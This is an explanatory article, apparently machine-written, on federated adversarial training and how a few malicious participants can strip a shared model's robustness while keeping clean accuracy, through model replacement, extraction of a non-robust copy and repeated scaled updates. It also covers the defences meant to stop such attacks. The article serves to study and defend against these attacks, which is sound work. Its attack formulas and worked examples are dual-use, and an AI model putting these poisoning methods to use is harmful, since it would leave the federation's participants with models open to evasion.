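# Can a few malicious participants weaken a jointly trained model's resistance to adversarial examples?

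## What does joint training for robustness involve, and who could sabotage it?

In federated learning, many parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each participant, called a "client" in most of the literature, trains the model on its own examples and sends a server only an update, which contains the changed weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts). The server combines the updates into the next version of the shared model. Adversarial training is a separate technique that hardens a model against inputs altered to fool it. Since 2020, researchers have combined the two so that participants can keep their data to themselves and still get a model that is hard to fool.

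The model's resistance to adversarial examples then depends on work that participants do where the server can't observe it. Experiments have tested whether a small minority of them can remove that resistance during training while the model still classifies ordinary inputs correctly. Most of the direct experiments date from 2020 to 2024 and use small image classifiers.

### Evasion attacks and adversarial training

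An evasion attack is a small change to a trained model's input, chosen to make the model answer wrongly. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) mentions a slightly altered stop sign that a classifier mistakes for a speed limit sign, and a spammer who writes messages to get past other people's filters.

Researchers limit the size of an adversarial change with a perturbation budget, ε, measured in a stated norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no single pixel may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed ε, so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated evasion attack.

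To find a damaging change, an attacker turns the machinery of training around. Training computes how the loss (a measure of how wrong the model's answer is) varies with the weights, and moves the weights so that the loss falls. The attacker computes how the loss varies with the input, and moves the input so that the loss rises. The cheapest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), does this in a single step of size ε. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps:

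$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel moves up or down by the same amount α. The projection Π then brings the result back into the allowed set S around the original image x. With an ℓ∞ budget, it clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. A common setting for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255. Without the projection, those steps could move a pixel by 20/255, which exceeds the budget.

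Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the main evidence that PGD is a fair test of robustness. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. A model's robust accuracy could still turn out lower under a stronger attack than the one used to measure it.

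PGD uses the gradient, which can't be computed without the model's weights. Outsiders may not have the weights, but every participant in federated learning does, because the server sends out the model in each round. Kim, Madaan and colleagues measured how much this access helps an attacker. With 40 participants on CIFAR-10, plain federated training gave 93% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy against insiders, under an ℓ2 budget of 4.5. Robust accuracy was only slightly higher, at 2%, against outsiders who had to build their attacks on a substitute model. The gap was larger on CelebA, a set of face photographs, where robust accuracy was 13% against outsiders and 0% against insiders.

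The defence that Mądry and colleagues proposed is to train on the attacks themselves. They wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part searches for the allowed change δ that most increases the loss on a given example, which is the attacker's problem. The outer part searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average over the data distribution 𝒟. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights as usual on the altered images with their correct labels. The old alterations no longer fit the updated weights, so alterations have to be computed again for the next batch. Ten-step PGD adds ten gradient computations per batch.

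One drawback of adversarial training is the extra computation it requires. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images. Adversarial training typically helps only against the type of alteration included in the training, according to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019).

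### One round of joint training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the name federated learning at Google. They had phones in mind, which hold photos and typed text (passwords included) that nobody should want to upload to a data centre. Their algorithm, federated averaging, repeats the following round:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the participants and sends them the current weights.
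2. Each of them runs one or more passes of ordinary gradient descent over its own data, in small batches, and so arrives at weights of its own.
3. Each sends these weights to the server.
4. The server averages them, giving more weight to participants with more data.

If participant k holds $n_k$ of the n training examples and everyone takes part, the last step is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

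Averaging the weights of several networks generally doesn't produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit classifiers that had started from different random weights and got a bad model. When two classifiers started from the same weights and each trained on its own 600 images, the average had a much lower loss on the full training set than either classifier. Federated averaging gives the networks a common starting point in every round.

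The server receives only model weights, never training data, so it cannot verify how those weights were produced. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that the averaging does not require knowing who sent each update, so participants could submit theirs anonymously through a network such as Tor. Anonymity would help protect participants' privacy but would also make a saboteur harder to trace.

Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, took what they described as the first known steps towards federated adversarial training. Only the second step of the round changes. A participant takes a batch of N examples, alters K of them with PGD, leaves the rest as they are, and follows the combined gradient

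$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta L\left(\theta, x_{\mathrm{adv}}^{(i)}, y^{(i)}\right) + \sum_{i=K+1}^{N} \nabla_\theta L\left(\theta, x^{(i)}, y^{(i)}\right)$$

The ratio K/N sets how much of the training goes into hardening the model, from 0, which is plain federated averaging, to 1, where every example is adversarial. *SAFE* (2026), a system for brain-computer interfaces, still follows this outline. Its participants generate adversarial examples and train on them locally, and the server combines the results. It uses one-step FGSM instead of PGD because the participants have little computing power.

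### How well it works when everyone is honest

Zizzo and colleagues first tried the protocol under easy conditions. All 51 participants had equal shares of the data and took part in every round, and K/N was 0.5. The table compares the resulting model's accuracy, in per cent, with that of a model trained centrally on the same data. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST of small pictures of clothing.

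| Data set | Budget ε (ℓ∞) | PGD steps | Clean, central | Clean, federated | Robust, central | Robust, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 40 of 0.01 | 99.15 | 99.09 | 92.76 | 90.92 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 15 of 0.01 | 89.33 | 88.67 | 80.35 | 69.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10 of 2/255 | 75.20 | 70.29 | 38.58 | 35.59 |

On CIFAR-10, joint training reduced robust accuracy from 38.58% to 35.59% and clean accuracy from 75.20% to 70.29%. These drops are modest, but robust accuracy was low to begin with, since Mądry and colleagues had reported 46% against PGD on the same data set three years earlier. Fashion-MNIST was the exception, with robust accuracy falling by 11 points and clean accuracy by less than one, even though there was no attacker in the system.

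Training was much harder under conditions closer to real use. Zizzo and colleagues used handwritten characters from 3,500 people, in 62 classes, and let only three participants train in each round. Training failed to converge with K/N at 0.5 or 1.0. They got it to work by setting K/N to 0.1 for the first 200 rounds and 0.8 for the remaining 2,300, which gave 33.69% robust and 72.28% clean accuracy. Plain averaging gave 0% robust and 82.61% clean accuracy. When they tested their models on these data with a longer attack (100 PGD iterations and 40 random restarts), robust accuracy dropped by a further 10 to 20%, and they did not know why.

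The survey had predicted some of these problems in 2019. Adversarial training can need many passes over the data, but training may use a phone's examples only a few times. Researchers had developed it mainly for data from a single distribution, but different people's data follow different distributions. Someone also has to choose ε without being able to inspect the data first.

Still, the method does harden models. Kim, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, compared plain and adversarial federated training on four data sets. Robust accuracy was 5% or less with plain training and between 11% and 52% with adversarial training. The effect on clean accuracy ranged from a loss of about five points to a gain of nearly three. A saboteur therefore has robustness to undo, and the instability probably helps, since an operator who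 finds weak robust accuracy in such a system has several innocent explanations for it.

### The saboteur's position and aim

*Lorica* (2025), a more recent method of federated adversarial training, points out that most such methods assume the participants are honest. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) describes how this assumption can fail when an attacker injects fake participants into the system or takes over real ones.

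How much harm one malicious participant can do depends on the kind of federation. If each round uses a few thousand phones out of hundreds of millions, a given phone may take part once or never. If the participants are a limited number of organisations, most take part in every round, and a single malicious one could have an enormous impact, according to the 2019 survey. It can also watch how the shared model changes and adapt its attack. Several malicious participants can coordinate within a round or across rounds.

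Attackers can use data poisoning or update poisoning. In data poisoning, someone alters training examples or labels, and the participant's software then trains on them normally. The participant may not know about the tampering if it happened where the data were collected. In update poisoning, the participant sends the server weights chosen by the attacker and need not train honestly. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this model poisoning and considers it most prevalent in federated learning and in attacks through software suppliers.

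Poisoned data change the update that a participant sends, so data poisoning is a special case of update poisoning, and a defence that copes with arbitrary updates copes with both. The survey conjectured in 2019 that update poisoning is provably stronger, but reported no formal result. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) cites later work suggesting that the two are equivalent in some respects, so the conjecture may have been premature. Data poisoning may also be possible through many more participants than update poisoning, which requires control of the software that sends the updates.

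As for the aim, the 2023 unhardening paper by Kim and colleagues states it as an optimisation problem. In the notation used above, it reads:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right] \le H$$

The saboteur tries to maximise the loss on adversarial examples, which adversarial training minimises. The constraint keeps the loss on unaltered inputs at or below H, so that the other participants find nothing wrong when they test the shared model on their own data. In terms of accuracy, the saboteur wants robust accuracy as low as possible while clean accuracy stays in the normal range.

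Ordinary training comes close to producing a model that is accurate on clean inputs but not robust. Plain federated training on CIFAR-10, for example, reaches 93% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. It is harder for attackers to make the shared model behave this way when most participants are training it to be robust in every round.

The usual classification of poisoning attacks doesn't cover this aim well. Nakada and colleagues divide attacks into untargeted ones, which lower accuracy across the whole test set, and targeted ones, of which the trigger backdoor is the best known. They argue that untargeted poisoning is relatively easy to notice because it lowers clean accuracy. To plant a backdoor, which leaves clean accuracy unchanged, the attacker trains the model on images that carry a particular mark and a false label, and the model later gives that label to any image with the mark.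 In the survey's example, a small visual artefact makes the model label green cars as "birds".

Like a backdoor, sabotage of robustness leaves clean accuracy normal, but it weakens the model on inputs in general, as an untargeted attack does, and requires no trigger. Whoever exploits it can choose the input and the wrong label at the time of the attack, and need not be the person who did the sabotage. For this reason, Kim and colleagues regard the pixel-pattern backdoor as strictly weaker than evasion attacks. However, a loss of robustness can be detected, at least in principle, because anyone who holds the model can run PGD on it and measure robust accuracy, whereas testing for a backdoor trigger requires some idea of what it looks like.

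*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* raised this idea in 2019, before the experiments. It mentioned in half a sentence that an adversary could use "untargeted attacks to degrade the effectiveness of adversarial training", and called work on such combined attacks speculative and largely unexplored.

### Rules for combining updates

Plain averaging offers no protection against any of this. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one malicious participant can dictate the result. Suppose m participants count equally, and the malicious one wants the average to be U. It subtracts the sum of the other participants' updates from m times U and sends the result, which makes the average exactly U. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the other updates. With many participants, the update it sends will often be huge, so a server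 that checks for outliers might catch it.

Robust aggregation builds on that chance. It replaces the average with a rule that limits what outliers can do. Much of this literature uses the word "Byzantine", which in computer science describes a machine that may behave in any way whatever. Four rules come up again and again:

- **Median:** for each weight separately, the server takes the median of the participants' values (Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, give the formal version).
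- **Trimmed mean:** for each weight, the server drops a fixed share of the largest and of the smallest values and averages the rest, again as defined by Yin and colleagues.
- **Krum:** the server keeps the single update that lies closest to its m − f − 2 nearest neighbours, by summed squared distance, where f is the number of malicious participants to be tolerated; this is the rule of Blanchard and colleagues.
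- **Bulyan:** the server applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to collect a set of plausible updates, and then for each weight averages the values nearest the median, as proposed in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018).

Papers sometimes use these names for different methods. The trimmed mean that Zizzo and colleagues tested keeps the m − 2f values closest to the median, which may differ from the values left after cutting an equal number from each end. Practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates, to Krum, although no one had proved MultiKrum robust until Bareilles and colleagues did so in February 2026.

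Each guarantee holds only up to some share of malicious participants. If f of the m participants are malicious, Krum requires m to be greater than 2f + 2, and Bulyan requires m to be at least 4f + 3. With 51 participants, Krum can therefore tolerate up to 24 malicious ones (47%) and Bulyan up to 12 (24%).

The guarantees cover the distance between the combined update and the average of the honest ones, not robust accuracy. Bareilles and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the squared distance under any rule is at least f/(m − 2f) times the variance among the honest updates, where f of the m participants are malicious. That factor is 0.44 when 12 of 51 participants are malicious and 8 when 24 are.

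## How can a few participants remove robustness through their updates?

If the server uses plain averaging, one participant can remove the shared model's robustness in a single round. It builds its update so that the average equals a model it has chosen, one that classifies ordinary inputs well but is vulnerable to evasion attacks. Kim and colleagues posted this attack in October 2023 under the name Adversarial Robustness Unhardening, and extended the paper in June 2025 with two more data sets and a version of the attack that works over many rounds.

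The attacker's objective includes the limit H on the loss for unaltered inputs. Without that limit, crude sabotage would count as a success, because a model that gets unaltered images wrong will get most altered ones wrong too. Kim and colleagues tried two crude methods for comparison, training on false labels and sending random noise. Both can lower robust accuracy by making the whole model worse.

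Ordinary training already produces a suitable model, so unhardening doesn't search for weights that solve the constrained problem. The attacker only has to obtain such a model and preserve its effect when the participants' updates are averaged.

### Replacing the shared model in one round

The method for making an attacker's model survive averaging predates unhardening. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues developed it for planting backdoors and called it model replacement.

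Let G be the shared model at the start of a round and R the non-robust model that the attacker wants in its place. Participant i sends weights $U_i$, which count for a fraction $1/\gamma_i$ of the average. With 40 equal participants, every γ is 40. The server computes

$$G_{\text{new}} = G + \sum_i \frac{1}{\gamma_i}\,(U_i - G)$$

The attacker, participant j, wants the left-hand side to equal R. Solving for its own update gives

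$$U_j = G + \gamma_j (R - G) - \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{\gamma_j}{\gamma_i}\,(U_i - G)$$

The last term contains the other participants' updates, which the attacker normally can't see. The proof by Blanchard and colleagues that one participant can dictate an average assumed this knowledge. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found a way to do without it. Late in training, the honest participants change the model little, and their changes partly cancel out, so the attacker can treat the last term as zero:

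$$U_j \approx \gamma_j (R - G) + G$$

Suppose a model has a single weight and is trained by 40 equal participants. The current weight G is 1, and the attacker wants to replace it with R = 0.2. The attacker sends 40 × (0.2 − 1) + 1 = −31. The other 39 participants send 1 because training no longer changes their weight. The average is (39 − 31)/40 = 0.2, which equals R.

The approximation causes only a small error. If the honest participants are still learning and each send 1.01, the average is about 0.21 instead of 0.2. The attacker multiplies its own change by 40, but the error is just the average honest change, which is not multiplied.

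A server that can inspect individual updates could easily spot an update of −31 among 39 updates of 1. But some federations use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this protocol would hide the attacker's update along with everyone else's.

Several attackers can also split the replacement among themselves. If N of them have equal weight, each multiplies R − G by γ/N instead of γ. Five attackers among the 40 would each send −5.4 in the example above, and ten would each send −2.2. The average is 0.2 either way. Under plain averaging, extra attackers make each update less conspicuous but don't make the replacement stronger.

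The attacker has to know the multiplier γ. To find it, Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest raising it a little in every round and testing the resulting shared model. An attacker trying to remove robustness could run PGD on the model as the test. The multiplier also depends on how the server weights the updates. If the server weights them by the amount of data, a participant with a tenth of all the examples needs a multiplier of only 10. If the server doesn't verify how much data participants report, an attacker could claim a larger share and send a smaller update.

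### What one attacker achieved

In their main test, Kim and colleagues gave a single attacker an already trained R, a model from plain federated training without adversarial examples. The table shows the set-up in the extended paper and the hardened models' percentage accuracy before any attack.

| Data set | Participants | One attacker's share | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
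| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 2.5% | 80.5 | 42.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 2% | 41.5 | 10.6 |
| CelebA | 40 | 2.5% | 80.9 | 51.6 |
| FakeNewsNet | 20 | 5% | 72.8 | 38.0 |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. For CelebA, the model classified each face by four yes-or-no attributes (smiling, male, wearing glasses, wearing a hat), which makes 16 classes. FakeNewsNet contains news articles that fact-checkers labelled true or false. Kim and colleagues turned each article into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and the evasion attacks changed those numbers instead of the words.

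On CIFAR-10, one attacker among 40 participants reduced robust accuracy from 42.7% to 0.4%. Clean accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, because adversarial training had lowered the hardened model's accuracy and the replacement model did not have that loss. Participants who checked only clean accuracy would have seen an improvement.

The attack also worked on the other three data sets when the server had no defence. The replacement models were again plainly trained and had robust accuracy of 5% or less, so a complete replacement leaves the shared model at that level. The damage therefore depends on how robust the model was before the attack. It had a lot of robustness to lose on CelebA and FakeNewsNet, but on CIFAR-100 the hardened model already failed on nearly nine in ten altered images.

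The 2023 version has the clearest evidence that the replacement is almost exact. It covers only the two CIFAR data sets, and its figures are also percentages.

| Data set | Measure | Plain training | Adversarial training | After one attacker's replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 83.9 | 78.1 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 15.4 | 66.2 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean | 53.9 | 48.4 | 53.8 |
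| CIFAR-100 | Robust | 16.9 | 42.8 | 16.1 |

The attacked models are within a percentage point of the plainly trained ones on every measure. The honest participants' last updates, which the approximation ignores, made almost no difference.

The hardened model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66.2% in the 2023 version and 42.7% in the 2025 version. The plain model also scored lower in 2025. A harder test may explain part of the difference.

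The 2025 test was not demanding. It used ten PGD steps of 0.01 with an ℓ2 budget of 4. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). If each step moves every value by 0.01, as the PGD formula prescribes, it adds at most 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.55, to the ℓ2 length of the change. PGD then needs at least eight of its ten steps to reach the edge of the budget, which leaves at most two for finding a more effective change there.

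A stronger test could only lower the 0.4% robustness measured after the attack, so that figure would stay near zero. The 42.7% measured before the attack is less certain. If a stronger test lowered it to 30%, for example, the attacker would have removed about 30 points of robustness instead of 42. One attacker would still have removed nearly all of the model's robustness.

The three image tasks used MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, and the news task used a shallow five-layer network. The small size of these networks probably matters little for the one-shot attack, because the arithmetic of replacement is the same for a network of any size, but it matters more for the steps that involve training. Kim and colleagues also divided the data among the participants with one fixed random seed, so the results don't show how much the outcome depends on the division.

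### Where the non-robust model comes from

Kim and colleagues call it unreasonable to assume that the attacker already has the plain model. Training one to the same clean accuracy takes about as much data as the whole federation has, and the attacker has only its own share. But it does receive the hardened model in every round. The paper's solution, ARU-Extract, is for a few colluding participants to make a copy of that model forget its hardening:

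1. The colluders keep a copy of the shared model.
2. They run PGD on their own images against the copy, and record the wrong class that the copy assigns to each altered image.
3. They train the copy on the altered images with those wrong classes as labels, combine their results, and repeat this for a number of rounds.
4. They use the copy as R and carry out the replacement together.

Steps 2 and 3 are adversarial training with the labels reversed. Suppose PGD alters a picture of a cat until the model classifies it as a dog. An honest participant trains the model to classify the altered picture as a cat, while a colluder trains it to classify the picture as a dog.

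The method relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an old skill when it trains only on something new. Independent evidence suggests that networks forget robustness easily, even when nobody is trying to remove it. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained a model to resist one type of attack and then trained it further against another. Training on the new attack alone usually made the model quickly lose its resistance to the old one. When the further training covered both attacks, a CIFAR-10 model kept an average robust accuracy of 50.75% across the two.

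Colluders who set out to remove robustness found it even easier. In the 2023 experiments, five colluders out of 40 (12.5%) trained their copy for 50 rounds. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 ended at 6.8%, compared with 15.4% for a model that was never hardened. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the altered images, which they say pushed the boundaries between classes into an even more fragile position than plain training does.

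Clean accuracy was lower than the hardened model's, though, at 66.7% against 78.1% on CIFAR-10 and 34.0% against 48.4% on CIFAR-100. Kim and colleagues describe the degradation as slight, but participants who tested the shared model on their own data would probably notice a loss of 11 or 14 points. The attack would then fail its own condition that ordinary performance stay normal.

The loss has two likely causes. The first is a shortage of data. If the shares are equal, five of 40 participants hold about 6,250 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and a network trained on so few for 50 rounds will overfit, learning those images at the expense of others. The second is the false labels, which teach the model wrong answers for images that still look almost exactly like the originals.

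The extended paper supports both explanations. To protect clean accuracy, the colluders altered only 30% of their images on CIFAR-100 and 50% on CelebA, and switched to unaltered images after five rounds. Robust accuracy still stayed low. Clean accuracy generally rose with the number of colluders, while robust accuracy was low regardless. A few participants evidently have enough data to destroy robustness, but they need more data to preserve clean accuracy at the same time.

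Extraction worked less well on FakeNewsNet because a model with only two possible answers can end up guessing, which gives 50% accuracy. On that dataset, the colluders instead trained a new model from scratch. Three of 20 participants (15%) could find a usable non-robust model this way, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the lower dimensionality of the data.

The single attacker with 2.5% of the federation therefore needs a model that it probably would not have. In the 2023 experiments, the attackers who colluded to make that model themselves were 12.5% of the federation, and their approach lowered clean accuracy.

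### Spreading the replacement over many rounds

Another weakness of a one-shot replacement is that honest participants keep training the model afterwards, which can gradually undo the attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw this with backdoors in an experiment with 100 participants, of whom the server picked ten per round, and a single attacker who took part once. The backdoor worked almost 100% of the time right after the attack, then gradually faded. Backdoors that resembled the honest participants' own data seemed to fade sooner. The researchers suspected that this was why the backdoor that made the model misclassify green cars faded sooner than the one for cars in front of a striped wall.

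Lost robustness should come back faster than a backdoor fades, because federated adversarial training works on robustness in every round, while honest training rarely touches a backdoor. Hardening a finished model can also be quick. *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* (2020) proposes short adversarial fine-tuning of an ordinary model, and reports a tenfold cut in running time. Honest participants who receive an unhardened model would in effect start such fine-tuning in the next round. A single attack should therefore work best just before training ends, and an attacker who starts earlier has to keep attacking.

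The repeated attack in the extended paper adds a factor β, between 0 and 1, that scales the replacement down:

$$U_j \approx \gamma_j\,\beta\,(R - G) + G$$

If the honest participants make no changes to the shared model, it moves a fraction β of the remaining distance towards R in each round. The next table uses the single-weight example again, with 40 participants, G = 1 and R = 0.2.

| Attackers | β | Each attacker sends | Shared model after one round |
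|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −31 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1 | −5.4 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.3 | −0.92 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

With β at 0.1, ten attackers each send 0.68 while everyone else sends 1, which is much less suspicious than −31. But the attack is slower, and after 20 such rounds the shared model would be at about 0.30, still short of its target.

A gradual attack passes through many mixtures of G and R, each of which has to work as a model. McMahan and colleagues found that this requires the two models to share a starting point, which a copy extracted from the shared model does by construction. Kim and colleagues also tested mixtures of a hardened and a plain model. Robustness fell gradually as the mixture shifted from the hardened model to the plain one, while clean accuracy stayed high.

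The attackers' problem gets harder once the model has moved away from the robust solution, because honest participants' updates are no longer close to zero and push the model back. Kim and colleagues conclude that the attackers have to estimate these updates and counteract them. But the honest updates are also larger and more varied, which makes malicious ones harder to detect.

A simple calculation illustrates this tug-of-war. It describes no real network and contains no measured values. Suppose that in each round the attackers move the model a fraction β of the way to R, and the honest participants move it a fraction r of the way to G*, the robust model they would reach on their own. The model stops moving when the two pulls cancel, so that β(R − G) + r(G* − G) = 0. Solving for G gives the balance point:

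$$G = \frac{\beta R + r\,G^*}{\beta + r}$$

Suppose R is 0.2, G* is 1 and r is 0.1. When β is 0.1, the two sides are equally strong and the model settles halfway between R and G*, at 0.6. It settles at 0.4 when β is 0.3, and only falls to 0.27 even when β is 1. To reach 0.2, the attackers would have to aim beyond it, and in a real network nothing guarantees that a model beyond R still classifies ordinary images correctly. If the attackers left, the gap to G* would shrink by a tenth per round and halve in about seven rounds.

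The number of attackers doesn't appear in the formula. A small group can make β as large as it likes by scaling up its updates, and the group's size affects r only slightly, by changing how much weight remains for the honest participants.

This changes when the server limits the size of an update. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes attackers who respond by training their model under a tighter limit, so that their update stays within the server's limit after the multiplication. If the server in the same illustration shrinks any update that differs from G by more than 2, a lone attacker among 40 can move the average by at most 2/40 = 0.05 per round. The attack stalls when the model has fallen to 0.5, where the honest pull is also 0.05. Two attackers can move the average by 0.1, which is enough to hold the model at 0.2, where the honest pull is 0.08.

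Kim and colleagues started the repeated attack on the CIFAR data sets after 150 rounds of honest adversarial training instead of the usual 200, because a real attacker would not wait for the model to converge. With no defence on the server, robustness fell sharply within a few rounds on all four data sets, so the honest participants' updates were clearly too weak to preserve it. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy stayed above 79%, at most 1.5 percentage points below the hardened model's 80.5%.

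The honest participants' defense may have been weaker than necessary because, to save computation, participants in these experiments refreshed their adversarial examples only once every ten rounds instead of for every batch. During an attack that takes a few rounds, most of them would have been training on examples computed against an earlier version of the model. Fresher examples might help honest participants withstand the repeated attack, but they would not help against a one-shot replacement, which overwrites the shared model however well they have trained it.

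### Later work

No one seems to have published a replication of unhardening or a direct successor to it as of early December 2026. The evidence for it comes from a single research group.

The closest later experiments are in *Lorica*. It uses pretrained vision transformers, a newer type of network than MobileNetV2, whose prior training was on a large image collection. Between 5% and 15% of the 15 participants were malicious, meaning one or two of them. These attackers flipped labels or used a known update-poisoning method called MPAF. Neither method is designed to keep clean accuracy normal, so the experiments don't show whether unhardening would work on these models.

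Systems of this kind could make it easier for an attacker to get a good R, because their participants start from a public model that has already learned to recognise images and fine-tune it for the task. A colluder could fine-tune the same public model without adversarial examples, and might need much less data than the colluders of 2023 did. That would weaken the main objection to the one-shot result, but it is untested.

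*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a coordinated attack on accuracy rather than robustness. Malicious participants first send their updates to a server run by the attacker, which adjusts them to look harmless before they go to the real server. On MNIST, the attack cut accuracy from 92.62% to 9.22%, about the level of random guessing, even though the real server used a defence that tracks each participant's past updates. Anyone who tests such a model will see at once that it is broken. Colluders who wanted to remove a model's robustness could use the same kind of coordination to train a non-robust copy and split up the updates needed to replace the shared model with it.

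## Why can robustness collapse while ordinary accuracy holds?

Kim and colleagues' replacement models classify ordinary images about as well as the hardened model, but fail on almost every altered one. A test on unaltered inputs measures how often the answers are right, but not which properties of the input they depend on, and an attacker can reverse some of those properties very easily.

### Strong and weak features

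Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, explained this with an artificial classification problem that has one strong feature and many weak ones. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) used a slightly different version in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, and it is the easier one to calculate with. The label y is +1 or −1, equally often, and the input consists of d + 1 numbers:

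$$x_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma^2), \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, \sigma^2)$$

The strong feature x₁ equals the label plus noise of size σ. Each weak feature has noise of the same size but only a small fraction η of the signal. Suppose there are d = 300 weak features, with η = 0.1 and σ = 1/3. A single weak feature then predicts the label correctly 62% of the time. All 300 together are almost never wrong, because their signals add up while their noise largely cancels out.

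Suppose two classifiers each compute a weighted sum of the features and output its sign. The ordinary classifier gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature a weight of η, which is the best choice for unaltered inputs. The robust classifier gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature a weight of 0.

Suppose the correct label is +1. The ordinary classifier's sum averages 1 + 300 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 4, with a standard deviation of 2/3. It errs only when noise lowers the sum by more than six standard deviations, which happens about once in a billion inputs. The robust classifier's sum averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1/3. It errs when noise lowers the sum by more than three standard deviations, so it is right 99.87% of the time.

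An attacker with a budget ε of 0.2 can shift every feature by that much. This lowers the strong feature's average only from 1 to 0.8, but it moves each weak feature's average from 0.1 to −0.1, so all 300 now point to the wrong label. Their contribution to the ordinary classifier's sum changes from +3 to −3. Even if the attacker leaves the strong feature alone, the sum averages −2, three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and robust accuracy is at most about 0.13%. The robust classifier's sum still averages 0.8, and its robust accuracy is 99.2%.

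The two classifiers' accuracy differs by 99 percentage points under attack but by only 0.13 points without one. On 1,000 unaltered inputs, the robust classifier should make about one error and the ordinary one none.

The next table applies the same calculation to classifiers between the two. The attacker now shifts all the features, including the strong one, so the last figure is below 0.13%.

| Weight on each weak feature | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
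|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87 | 99.2 |
| 0.01 | 99.99 | 93.0 |
| 0.025 | over 99.99 | 55.5 |
| 0.05 | over 99.99 | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | over 99.99 | 0.05 |

The strong feature has a weight of 1, and 300 other weights are 0.025 each. The attacker can exploit all 300 at once, so robustness disappears even though clean accuracy improves slightly.

Ordinary training tends to find the ordinary classifier, because any feature that correlates with the label, however weakly, helps to lower the loss. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for one standard type of linear classifier. Adversarial training finds the robust one because the weak features point the wrong way in the altered examples, so relying on them raises the loss. (Tao and colleagues show that an attacker can prevent this by altering the training data so that the weak features become stronger.)

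Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained on real images of handwritten digits. The ordinarily trained classifier put weight even on pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a certain threshold. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when they gave it only the well-correlated pixels. When they added more pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

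### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

In the example above, robustness costs almost no clean accuracy. It costs more in the original version by Tsipras and colleagues, where the strong feature is simply wrong some of the time. It matches the label with probability p, say 95%, so a classifier that relies on it alone can't do better than 95%. They proved that any classifier with a clean error rate of at most δ has a robust accuracy of at most

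$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

once the attacker's budget is at least 2η. With p at 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

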